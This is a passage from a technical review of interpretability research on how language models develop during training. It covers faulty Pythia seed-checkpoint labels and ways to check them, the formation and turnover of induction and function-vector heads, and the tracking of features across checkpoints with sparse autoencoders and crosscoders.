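At least one published comparison depends on the faulty labels. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) estimated how far individual training examples move a model towards its final weights in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*. The estimates followed a very similar pattern across the weight-seed models and varied somewhat more across the data-seed models, so the team cautiously suggested that data order may matter more than initial weights. But the weight-seed models all had the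 same initial weights, so their similarity cannot show that changing those weights has little effect. The team's broader finding, that the pattern is largely stable across seeds, is much less affected because it also rests on the main runs.

The same labels could also lead to the opposite mistake. A researcher who found a large difference between a weight-seed model and Pythia-160M would naturally attribute it to the initial weights, although both models started with the same ones.

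Tang and colleagues trained two replacements with new initial weights and the original data order. To isolate the effect of changing hardware and software, they also retrained Pythia-160M itself, once with the original version of the training software and once with a newer one. The two versions have different learning-rate schedules. In the original, the rate reaches its minimum around step 115,000 and stays there, while in the newer one it keeps falling until step 143,000. Summed over the run, the newer schedule's learning rate is about 6% higher. A replacement run can therefore introduce a new difference even when its settings look the same.

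PolyPythias, the collection from van der Wal and colleagues, lists training-data information for each seed, but Nishida and colleagues had to leave out seed 2 because its data indices were missing. That left three main runs at 410M, one of which is a known outlier whose training went wrong. A missing file does not distort a measurement, but here it left only two normal runs to compare.

### How to check a suite before using it

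On hosting sites such as Hugging Face, a label such as "step1000" can point to new files after a repair. Each upload has a permanent identifier, which researchers should record along with the file format they loaded. Recording these details doesn't detect faults, but it lets others check later whether a known fault affects a result.

It also prevents confusion between releases. Using the early release avoids the copied 2.8B files but brings back the inconsistencies that EleutherAI's retraining removed. EleutherAI's *Pythia-2.8B*, a model card for the early release, describes some models that ran for 71,500 steps with batches twice as large, though their checkpoints are labelled up to step 143,000. For these models, "step 1000" means 500 updates, although the number of tokens implied by the label is still right.

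Researchers can find duplicate weight files by comparing the hash of every file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and with a secure method such as SHA-256, two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. Hugging Face displays the hash of each weight file, so researchers can compare all 154 checkpoints of the 2.8B model, at 5.7 gigabytes each, without downloading about 875 gigabytes. They should compare hashes across related models as well as within one series, because the split 2.8B files differ from one another and match only the deduplicated model's files.

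Hashing misses near-copies and identical weights saved in different formats. It also misses a file that comes from the wrong run but duplicates no other file, as in Pythia-1B. Measuring the distance between neighbouring checkpoints can reveal such a file. Steps 0 and 1 should hold the same weights if the learning rate is zero at the first step, as in Pythia-160M, so a match there is harmless.

Comparing the initial weights of two runs shows whether they started from different random weights. Two independent sets of random weights are almost perpendicular, so the distance between them is about √2 (1.41) times the length of either one. A distance of zero means the two sets are the same. The comparison should cover only the randomly initialised parameters, because the rest match in every run. In Pythia-160M, 98 of the 148 blocks of parameters start at fixed values. Checking step 0 alone would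 miss the fault in the weight-seed models, so the comparison also needs to include step 1.

Fully trained Pythia models also still contain a trace of their initial weights. The matrix that converts tokens to vectors has a few rows that correspond to no token. Training text never changes these rows, and weight decay, a routine shrinking of the weights, shortens them without changing their direction. In the final weight-seed models, they still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as at step 1. Tang and colleagues also used the amount of shrinkage to find the difference in learning-rate schedules. The rows can't be used to check the order of the data.

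If two runs share their initial weights and data, their first updates should be nearly the same. Comparing those updates can catch leftover optimizer state, which comparing weights alone would miss. The comparison does not identify the cause of a mismatch, since different data would also produce one. It also requires checkpoints from the first few steps, which most suites lack.

**Rare tokens' embeddings can help identify the data order.** Each token has its own row in the embedding matrix, and early in training a row changes noticeably only if its token has appeared in the text. Most tokens appear in the first batch, but the set of rows that have not yet moved depends on the order of the data. To compare two runs, Tang and colleagues divided the number of tokens unmoved in both runs by the number unmoved in at least one. A result of 1 means the two sets of unmoved tokens are identical, and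 0 means they have no tokens in common.

The team checked the method against the text that Pythia-160M trained on. It was accurate except in one early interval of one weight-seed model, where some updates were too small for the number format to record. The method can't detect a change in data order later in training, once nearly every token has appeared, but it needs no retraining. It could help settle the doubts about Pythia-2.8B, because researchers can work out from each published corpus which tokens the model should have seen in its first few batches.

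## When do circuits form during training, and do they last?

Researchers know most about the formation of the circuit that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Its main component is the induction head. In most of the public models researchers have tested, induction heads form within the first few percent of training. Later changes are harder to describe, because a model can keep solving a task in the same way while the heads involved change.

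### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C A B and the model has to predict the next one. The tokens might be fragments of a surname that never appeared in the training data. The natural guess is C, because C followed B last time. A transformer can arrive at this guess with two attention heads in different layers:

1. At every position, a previous-token head in an earlier layer copies the identity of the preceding token into the hidden state. The third position, which holds C, now also carries the information that B came before it.
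2. At the fifth position, where the current token is B, the induction head compares B with the information stored at earlier positions. It finds a match at the third position.
3. The induction head attends to the third position and copies the token there, which raises the score of C.

The rule works for any tokens because it depends on the context, not on memorized word pairs. In a standard transformer, it needs at least two layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output from an earlier layer.

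*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic, defines an induction head by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and raise that token's prediction score. Because the tokens are random, the model can't use its knowledge of the language to predict them. Researchers usually track a head through training by its prefix-matching score, the average share of attention it gives to the correct earlier token.

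The team also measured how much a whole model benefits from earlier text. The in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. If the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4, which means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

### An abrupt change early in training

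Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers throughout training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning (the benefit from earlier text) rose abruptly from below 0.15 to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. It then stayed at that level for the rest of training in both small and large models. Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss also fell faster for a while, which left a visible bump in a curve that otherwise flattened steadily. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

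The effect shows up in individual words. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Two things that appear together may still have separate causes, so the team changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing the current position with a vector called a key at each earlier position. In the "smeared key" version, each head can blend a position's key with the key of the position before it:

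new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. The blended key contains information about the preceding token, so the head no longer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning too, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before.

The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning is strong for small models, because ablating these heads in small models without MLPs removed almost all of the in-context learning. The team did not run ablations on its largest models and had only about 15 checkpoints for each. It also suggested that models may learn at this stage to combine the work of different layers, which would be a common cause of induction heads and other mechanisms.

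### Do public models show the same timing?

Anthropic's models were not public, so other researchers had to repeat the observation on different models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that induction heads emerged in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that they emerged at around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, in seven Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B parameters. Both results are slightly earlier than Anthropic's window, and both studies confirm that model size has little effect on the timing.

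The settings of the training run matter more. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with many combinations of batch size and context length, the number of tokens in each training sequence. They added Pythia models and fitted a formula to the results:

tokens seen at onset ≈ 574,000 × (sequences per batch)^0.63 × (context length)^0.38

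The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observations, and adding model size did not significantly improve the fit. According to the formula, doubling the batch size makes induction heads appear after 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. Anthropic's window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is therefore unlikely to apply to models trained with very different settings.

For Pythia's settings, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, near step 390. Aoyama and colleagues date the point where the prefix-matching score starts to climb, so this estimate is consistent with a score that becomes conspicuous only around step 1,000. In their experiments, models with a context of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads, presumably because such short sequences contain too few repetitions. Varying the number of repeated word pairs at a fixed context length made the heads stronger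 or weaker, but they appeared at about the same time.

Circuit formation is harder to date in the OLMo models. Aoyama and colleagues left them out because the first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, probably came too late. By contrast, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) dates the induction circuit in OLMo 1B, a predecessor of OLMo 2, to 23 billion tokens, although Xu also sampled the model's first checkpoint, at 2 billion, and another at 10 billion. OLMo 1B saw about as many tokens per step as Pythia, so the formula does not explain the delay. Part of the delay may come from Xu's criterion, which counts a head only if its attention to the correct token is at least 50 times a baseline. Measuring the prefix-matching score on the same checkpoints would show whether the circuit really formed late. For OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, Xu's date of 20 billion tokens is only an upper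 limit because no earlier checkpoint exists.

### Four tasks followed through Pythia

An induction head is a single component with a simple function. Tigges and colleagues studied when complete circuits for recognisable tasks appear during training. They chose four tasks that other researchers had already analysed in fully trained models.

| Task | Example | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Prefer "Mary" to "John" |
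| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | Prefer "he" to "she" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Prefer endings above 32 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | Prefer "are" to "is" |

To find a circuit, the team paired each prompt with a corrupted one that calls for a different answer, for instance one where Mary gives the drink. It then estimated how much the model's answer would change if each connection between heads and MLPs carried the corrupted information. Testing the connections one by one would have taken too long across so many checkpoints, so the team used gradients to estimate all the effects in a few passes through the model. It ranked the connections and searched for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when everything outside the set was corrupted.

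The team did this for the checkpoints of Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B. For the 6.9B and 12B models, it measured only task performance. Circuits found in the earliest checkpoints mean little, because a model that cannot yet do a task has no mechanism for doing it. The 2.8B results also need some caution because of the faulty files described above. The model's scores changed during training, so the files were not all copies of one checkpoint, but they could still have come from the deduplicated model.

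The components appeared at about the same time as the abilities they support. Performance on the greater-than task rose immediately after induction heads formed. Successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a series, such as 12 after 11, emerged at a similar time. The important components for indirect object identification are name-mover heads, which attend to the correct name and copy it. They emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens into training, during or just before the rise in performance.

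Larger models did not always learn sooner. On indirect object identification, models from 410M to 2.8B parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned at about the pace of the 160M model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that how quickly the necessary attention heads form limits the speed of learning, and that extra size does not remove this limit.

### The method can outlast the heads

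After a circuit forms, its members keep changing. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head lost that role near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 took it up. Performance on the tasks stayed stable during these changes.

To find out whether the method also stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the fully trained Pythia-160M identifies the indirect object. Induction heads detect that one name has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads use this to direct the name-mover heads away from the repeated name. The name movers then copy the other name, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

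For each of these steps, the team ablated the heads expected to carry it out and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every head that could contribute at that point. A result of 100% would mean that the expected heads account for the whole effect. The team did this for models from 160M to 2.8B parameters, using every checkpoint of the smallest model after its circuit had formed and about a third of the checkpoints of the others. The results were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles.

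This is good evidence that the method persists, but it covers only one simple task in one model family. With a result just above 50%, the model could also be using another method alongside the known one. The team expects that results may differ on harder tasks, which models can solve in more than one way.

Researchers usually measure how much a circuit's components change between two checkpoints with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of components in both versions of the circuit divided by the number in at least one. Tigges and colleagues compared each circuit with those from earlier checkpoints, giving recent ones more weight. Circuits were more stable in larger models and fluctuated most in the 70M and 160M models. The gendered-pronoun circuit still changed considerably late in training.

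Xu found even more turnover in the induction circuits of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The similarity between the circuit at formation and the final one was only 0.29 to 0.33, yet about two-thirds of the final circuit's heads could be identified early on. Both can be true because similarity is the number of heads the two circuits share, divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. If a circuit has ten heads when it forms and six at the end, with four in common, then two-thirds of the final heads were there from the start, but the similarity is 4/12, or 0.33. Two sets of ten heads picked at random from Pythia 1B's 128 would have a similarity of only about 0.04.

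Low similarity between circuits at different checkpoints can exaggerate how much the model changed. If two heads do nearly the same job, a tiny shift in their scores can change which one a search for the smallest circuit selects. Xu's method, which selects heads by what they attend to, can instead miss heads that still matter. When Xu ablated heads that had stopped looking like induction heads, those that had come to attend to earlier copies of the current token still contributed to induction, but those that had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text, did not.

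### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

Some heads stop being part of the induction circuit during training and take on a more complex function. The evidence comes from Yin and Steinhardt's study of how models learn a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, from a few examples in the prompt. Earlier researchers had found that the average output of certain heads, called a function vector, works as a compact description of the task. Adding it to a model's hidden states can make the model perform the task without any useful examples.

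To score a head for this role, Yin and Steinhardt gave the model examples with shuffled answers, so the model could not infer the task from them. They then replaced the head's output with its average over prompts with correct examples. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's function-vector score.

Across eight checkpoints of each of the seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared near step 1,000. Function-vector heads appeared near step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and grew stronger until the end of training. The step for function-vector heads is approximate because there were so few checkpoints. Many of these heads started out as strong induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head that finished as a strong induction head had ever had a high function-vector score.

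Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction may help a head learn the more effective function-vector mechanism, after which the head stops performing induction, although this does not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, a function-vector head may combine induction with something else, and its induction score falls because its attention serves several purposes. But they also found that removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour still did serious damage, which fits poorly with this second explanation. They lean towards the first and propose testing it by removing induction heads during training.

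The study also found that, in models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads with low function-vector scores hurt learning from examples no more than ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads hurt it badly. But in models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for Anthropic's in-context learning score, which is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. That score is therefore a poor measure of how well a large model learns a task from examples. Induction heads may still help early in training, since accuracy on these tasks started to rise when the heads appeared, long before step 16,000.

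### Copying, withholding and retrieval in OLMo 2

Researchers can use stronger models to study tasks that Pythia never learns. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how fully trained models label sentences with arbitrary words. A prompt might pair sentences about food with "foo" and film reviews with "bar", then end with a new sentence about food. The model can only infer the correct answer, "foo", from the prompt.

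To see how this ability develops, Gao and Gao tested six checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and five of OLMo 2 7B on two kinds of prompt, with 30 prompts of each kind. Every prompt had four labelled sentences. One kind used two labels twice each, and the other used four different labels. Gao and Gao looked for three behaviours. The simplest is copying a label that has occurred twice. The second is withholding, in which the model gives no label when none has repeated and the prompt therefore offers little sign of a consistent rule. The third is retrieval by class, in which the model favours the label of a similar sentence even though no label has repeated.

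| Behaviour | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | Present at the first checkpoint tested (21B tokens) | Present at the first checkpoint tested (42B tokens) |
| Withholding a label | Appears between 315B and 839B tokens | Present at the first checkpoint tested |
| Retrieval by class | Absent up to 4T tokens | Present by 630B tokens |

Gao and Gao conclude that models learn copying first, withholding second and retrieval last. They argue that this order is necessary, because a model can't hold back from copying before it has learned to copy. The data fit this order, but neither model shows the full sequence. The 7B model shows retrieval arriving after the other two, but it already did both of those at its first checkpoint, so the evidence that copying comes before withholding is from the 1B model alone.

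The evidence for withholding in the 1B model is fairly clear. The model gave a label to 60–73% of the prompts without repetition at the first three checkpoints, and to 3–17% at the last three. Retrieval in the 7B model is less certain. Its accuracy at 630 billion tokens was 67%, but with 30 prompts the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 84%. The model still favoured the right label on average at 3.9 trillion tokens, which makes a chance result less likely.

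Neither series shows when copying began. Ai2's rerun of the start of OLMo 2 1B could help narrow this down. Gao and Gao also tested six checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, but all six performed at chance, so the results provide no evidence about the order.

As in Pythia, a model's behaviour can stay stable while its internals change. Gao and Gao ablated 16 heads that detect repeated labels. After the ablation, the early 7B model gave a label more often when none had repeated, while the finished 7B model did so less often.

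### Is the change really sudden?

Induction heads seem to appear suddenly, while function-vector heads strengthen over most of training. But a sudden change in performance can also come from parts that would each develop gradually on their own. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a small two-layer transformer trained to match images to labels. Each sequence contained two labelled images and a third for the model to label, and the labels changed between sequences. At first the model learned only to choose one of the two labels in the sequence, which gave it 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100%.

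All eight heads in the second layer came to behave somewhat like induction heads, and their contributions added up. Removing the strongest one left accuracy at about 98%, and so did removing the other seven. The model could also learn the task with only one of these heads active throughout training, but it took longer. Because of this redundancy, ablating a single head in a checkpoint study may show no effect even when the head contributes to the task.

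To explain the jump, the team identified three parts of the computation: passing on information about the previous token, matching the current token to it, and copying the answer. They then fixed some parts at their ideal values from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. When they fixed two parts, the third improved smoothly from the beginning. When the model had to learn all three together, the plateau and the jump returned.

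A simple calculation shows why. Suppose three parts have strengths a, b and c, and the model succeeds when the product abc reaches 1. With a loss of ½(1 − abc)², the pressure to increase a is (1 − abc) × bc. This pressure is about 0.01 when all three strengths are 0.1, and about 0.22, or 22 times as strong, when all three are 0.5. Each part therefore learns slowly while the others are weak, and then they all learn faster together. If b and c equal 1 from the start, the pressure on a is 0.9 when a is 0.1, and it falls steadily as a approaches 1.

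The jump came later when the data made either part of the circuit harder to learn. More image classes slowed matching, and more labels slowed copying. These results come from a tiny model on an artificial task, and nobody can repeat the experiment on a published checkpoint suite because it requires intervening during training.

Learning a simpler solution can also delay a better one. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences in which each token depends on the one before. The models first gave every token the same probability, then predicted whichever tokens were common in the sequence, and only later switched rapidly to using pairs of tokens. The team found evidence that the second stage delayed the third. Sudden changes also occur outside induction. Angelica Chen and colleagues found that attention to syntax emerged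 abruptly in BERT, though some of the apparent suddenness of such changes can come from the choice of measure.

Whether a change looks abrupt also depends on the spacing of the checkpoints. Xu describes the spread of attention sinks in OLMo 1B as a sharp transition because the share of heads acting as sinks rose from 7% to 70% between two consecutive sampled checkpoints. But those checkpoints are at 117 and 264 billion tokens, a gap half as long as a whole Pythia run. In Pythia 1B, where Xu's checkpoints were closer together, sinks spread gradually. Ai2 has published many more OLMo checkpoints than the ten Xu sampled, and the ones inside that gap would show whether the rise was sharp.

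## How can a feature be followed from one checkpoint to the next?

Attention heads are easy to track because each has a fixed place in the network, even if its function changes. A feature is harder to track because it is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a model can encode the same property along different directions at different points in training. Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions, and a model marked plural nouns by adding the vector (1, 0) at step 2,000 and (0.6, 0.8) at step 10,000. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.6, so a researcher who kept measuring along the first direction would see the signal fall by 40%, although the model marks plurals as strongly as before.

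Researchers have to find the features at each checkpoint and work out which ones correspond across checkpoints. They usually find the features with sparse autoencoders.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model has to represent far more properties of text than its hidden states have dimensions (768 in Pythia-160M). According to the superposition hypothesis, it gives each property its own direction and lets the directions overlap, which works because only a few properties are present at any one token. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites each hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, called a dictionary:

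encoder: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

decoder: x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The encoder calculates an activation fᵢ for every feature i by comparing x with a learned vector eᵢ. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so most features are inactive at any given token. The decoder then adds up the directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation, to produce x̂, an approximation of the original hidden state. The terms bᵢ and c are learned constants. Training minimises

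loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that increases with each feature's activation. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The directions dᵢ usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve every activation and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

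The result is a numbered list of unnamed features. To label one, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common.

### Why separate dictionaries do not line up

Training one autoencoder per checkpoint and pairing features with similar directions is unreliable, because autoencoders can learn different features even from the same model and text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the finished Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the autoencoder's seed. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder vectors did too. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For larger autoencoders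 trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

If a researcher used this method to compare a checkpoint with itself, 58% of its features would seem to have disappeared. Training more autoencoders reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in one dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret.

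The overlap fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training. It was also higher with the penalty shown above than with TopK, a common alternative that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features that don't recur have little individual effect on the model's predictions. As a group, they occupy a region of the space that does recur, so different autoencoders seem to divide the same region in different ways. This is reassuring for describing a model as a whole, but it doesn't help in following one particular feature. The methods below link the checkpoints while the dictionary is being trained, so there is no need to match finished dictionaries.

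### SAE-Track: starting each autoencoder from the previous one

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called SAE-Track in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. It trains an autoencoder on the first checkpoint, then continues training a copy of it on the next checkpoint, and so on. Each dictionary entry starts as a copy of the entry with the same number in the previous dictionary, so this number identifies the feature across checkpoints. The later autoencoders also need much less training. In one example, the first needed 300 million tokens and each later one only 5 or 15 million. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, uses a similar idea to follow features through fine-tuning.

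The method assumes that hidden states change little from one checkpoint to the next. Xu and colleagues prove that a single training step can move them only a limited distance if the gradients are bounded and the learning rate is small. But most neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the team used only every fifth checkpoint after step 23,000. The proof makes the approach plausible but doesn't guarantee that a feature keeps the same number across checkpoints.

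The main experiments used the deduplicated Pythia-410M. The team distinguished token-level features, which respond to one token such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to related tokens. One concept-level feature responded to both "authentication" and the code fragment "getRole()". Token-level features were present even in the untrained model, presumably because each token starts with its own random vector. Concept-level features formed during training, and some token-level features became more selective. One token-level feature responded to every use of "firm" at step 0, including "hold firm", but by the end of training it responded only when the word meant a company.

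To measure how a feature forms, the team took the passages that activated it most at the end of training, typically 25, and ran them through the earlier checkpoints:

progress = average similarity among these hidden states − average similarity among random hidden states

If a feature's examples have an average cosine similarity of 0.7 and random examples have 0.2, progress is the difference, 0.5. Token-level features scored high from the start, while concept-level features started lower and mostly rose gradually. Because the examples come from the finished model, the measure tracks how surviving features formed but misses those that the model developed and later lost.

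The team also compared each feature's decoder direction at each checkpoint with its final direction. For most features, the similarity was low at first, rose quickly in the middle of training and levelled off late. This change in direction, called feature drift, continued even after the features' meanings had settled, judging by the examples that activated them most strongly. A linear probe trained on the finished model can therefore fail on an earlier checkpoint that encodes the same property along a different direction.

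Some numbered features changed meaning completely. The model may have reorganised itself, or the autoencoder may have reused an entry for something else, and the method alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, describing SAE-Track as a way to study overall dynamics and saying that strictly tracking the initial features is not feasible.

Early features might also fill the dictionary and leave no room for later ones, which would make the features seem to stabilise. To test this, the team ran the process backwards, starting from the finished model's autoencoder, and found the same overall pattern of formation and drift. This is good evidence for the general pattern, but it does not show that a particular dictionary entry would connect the same early and late features in both directions.

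The results were similar in Pythia models of 160M and 1.4B parameters and in most of the GPT-2 runs tested. In one small GPT-2 model, nearly all hidden states pointed the same way early in training. Random hidden states were then almost as similar to one another as a feature's own examples were, so the progress measure dropped to near zero and tracking became unreliable around that point.

### Crosscoders: one set of activations for all checkpoints

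A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several sources at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it at Anthropic to compare layers and models. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied it to checkpoints. For each token x in a text, their crosscoder takes the hidden states aᵗ(x) from every checkpoint t and calculates a single set of activations f(x). It then reconstructs each checkpoint's hidden state with a separate decoder:

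f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eᵗaᵗ(x) + b)

âᵗ(x) = Dᵗf(x) + cᵗ

loss = Σₜ ‖aᵗ(x) − âᵗ(x)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ(x) × ‖dᵢᵗ‖)

Eᵗ and Dᵗ are the encoder and decoder matrices for checkpoint t, and dᵢᵗ is the decoder vector of feature i at that checkpoint. The function σ removes weak activations, and Ω is the sparsity penalty. A feature is identified by the set of tokens that activate it, so its direction can differ at every checkpoint.

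The decoder norm, ‖dᵢᵗ‖, is the length of the decoder vector. It tracks the feature's rise and fall because a decoder vector is useful only at checkpoints where the model encodes the property. At other checkpoints, the vector adds error to the reconstruction and increases the penalty, so training shrinks it.

A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and the property adds a vector of length s to the hidden state at one checkpoint. If the decoder vector points in the right direction and has length n, and the penalty is simply proportional to n, the feature's share of the loss is

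(s − n)² + λn

This is smallest when n = s − λ/2, or when n = 0 if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a property of strength 1 gets a norm of 0.8, and one of strength 0.15 gets a norm of 0. The norm follows the property's strength, but a weak property may not show up on the curve.

The same approach works on weights. *Learning to Read Out*, for example, fits a crosscoder to the readout.

### When features appear in Pythia

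Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. The crosscoders had up to 98,304 features for the small model and 32,768 for the large one.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialisation features were present in the random network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Emergent features began to form mainly around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, and peaked at different times later. This timing is approximate because the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000. Step 1,000 also falls within Pythia's learning-rate warmup, but when *Learning to Read Out* halved the warmup, the timing of readout features did not noticeably change.

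Feature directions changed most around step 1,000. Directions before that step were nearly perpendicular to those after it. The directions drifted more slowly later, and the final ones still resembled those just after step 1,000.

Ge and colleagues found that most features, once formed, lasted for more than 60% of the sampled checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, since only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) date from that step or later. Some features appeared abruptly and others gradually. SAE-Track showed mostly gradual formation, but the two results don't directly conflict, because SAE-Track measured the similarity of a feature's examples, while Ge and colleagues measured the decoder norm.

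More complex features tended to peak later, but the tendency was weak. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. In the 6.9B model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Most induction features, which respond to repeated sequences, appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

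The team proposes that pre-training has two stages. In the first, statistical stage, the model learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. The team compared the model's predictions with these frequencies in real text. The differences shrank rapidly early in training, and the loss approached the best value a model could reach from these frequencies alone. Further improvement required the second, feature-learning stage, in which the model forms many sparse features.

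The arrangement of the features changed at about the same time. The team calculated how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

Here d̂ᵢ is dᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature perpendicular to all others has a value of 1, and two equally strong features that point the same way have a value of ½ each. The total over all features fell before the turning point and then rose. In Pythia-160M, it reached about 70% of the number of dimensions. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the initial features being compressed to make room for new ones.

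The evidence that the model learns simple frequencies first is strong, but the claim that features form only afterwards is less certain because it depends on what the crosscoder can detect. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features exist from initialisation, so this two-stage account describes the middle layers better than the whole network.

### What a decoder-norm curve can show

Consider an invented feature that responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students". A crosscoder gives it these values at four checkpoints, with the norms scaled so that the largest is 1:

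| Step | Decoder norm | Cosine similarity with the final direction |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the onset is step 1,000, so the feature passed the threshold between steps 512 and 1,000. It was strongest at step 10,000 among these four checkpoints, though the true peak could lie anywhere between steps 1,000 and 143,000. The last column shows that the feature's direction kept changing after onset, which the norms alone would not show.

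The feature may already have been present at step 512 despite its norm of 0.05, because the penalty can remove a weak signal. The later fall to 0.70 could also occur without the model encoding the property less strongly, because Ge and colleagues scale the hidden states of every checkpoint to the same average length. For example, if the property always adds a vector of length 3 while the average length of the hidden states grows from 30 to 43, its scaled strength falls from 0.10 to 0.07, the same 30% drop.

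Only the shape of a feature's unscaled curve has a clear meaning. Doubling a feature's activations and halving all its decoder vectors leaves every reconstruction the same, so a feature with a higher curve is not necessarily stronger. Finding out whether the model uses the feature requires an intervention, not just the curve.

### Weighing features by their effect on grammar

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study which features matter for subject-verb agreement at different points in training. The researchers measured a model's error on each prompt from the probabilities of the wrong and the correct verb form:

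m = ln p(wrong) − ln p(correct)

A feature's indirect effect (IE) is the increase in m when the researchers set its activation to zero. If removing a feature halves the probability of the correct answer and leaves the wrong one unchanged, its indirect effect is ln 2, or 0.69. The relative indirect effect (RelIE) at checkpoint k then compares the checkpoints in a crosscoder:

RelIEₖ = |IEₖ| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

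A feature with effects of 0, 0.23 and 0.69 at three checkpoints gets RelIE values of 0, 0.25 and 0.75. RelIE shows when a feature mattered most, but not how much. It also ignores the sign of the effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same value at both.

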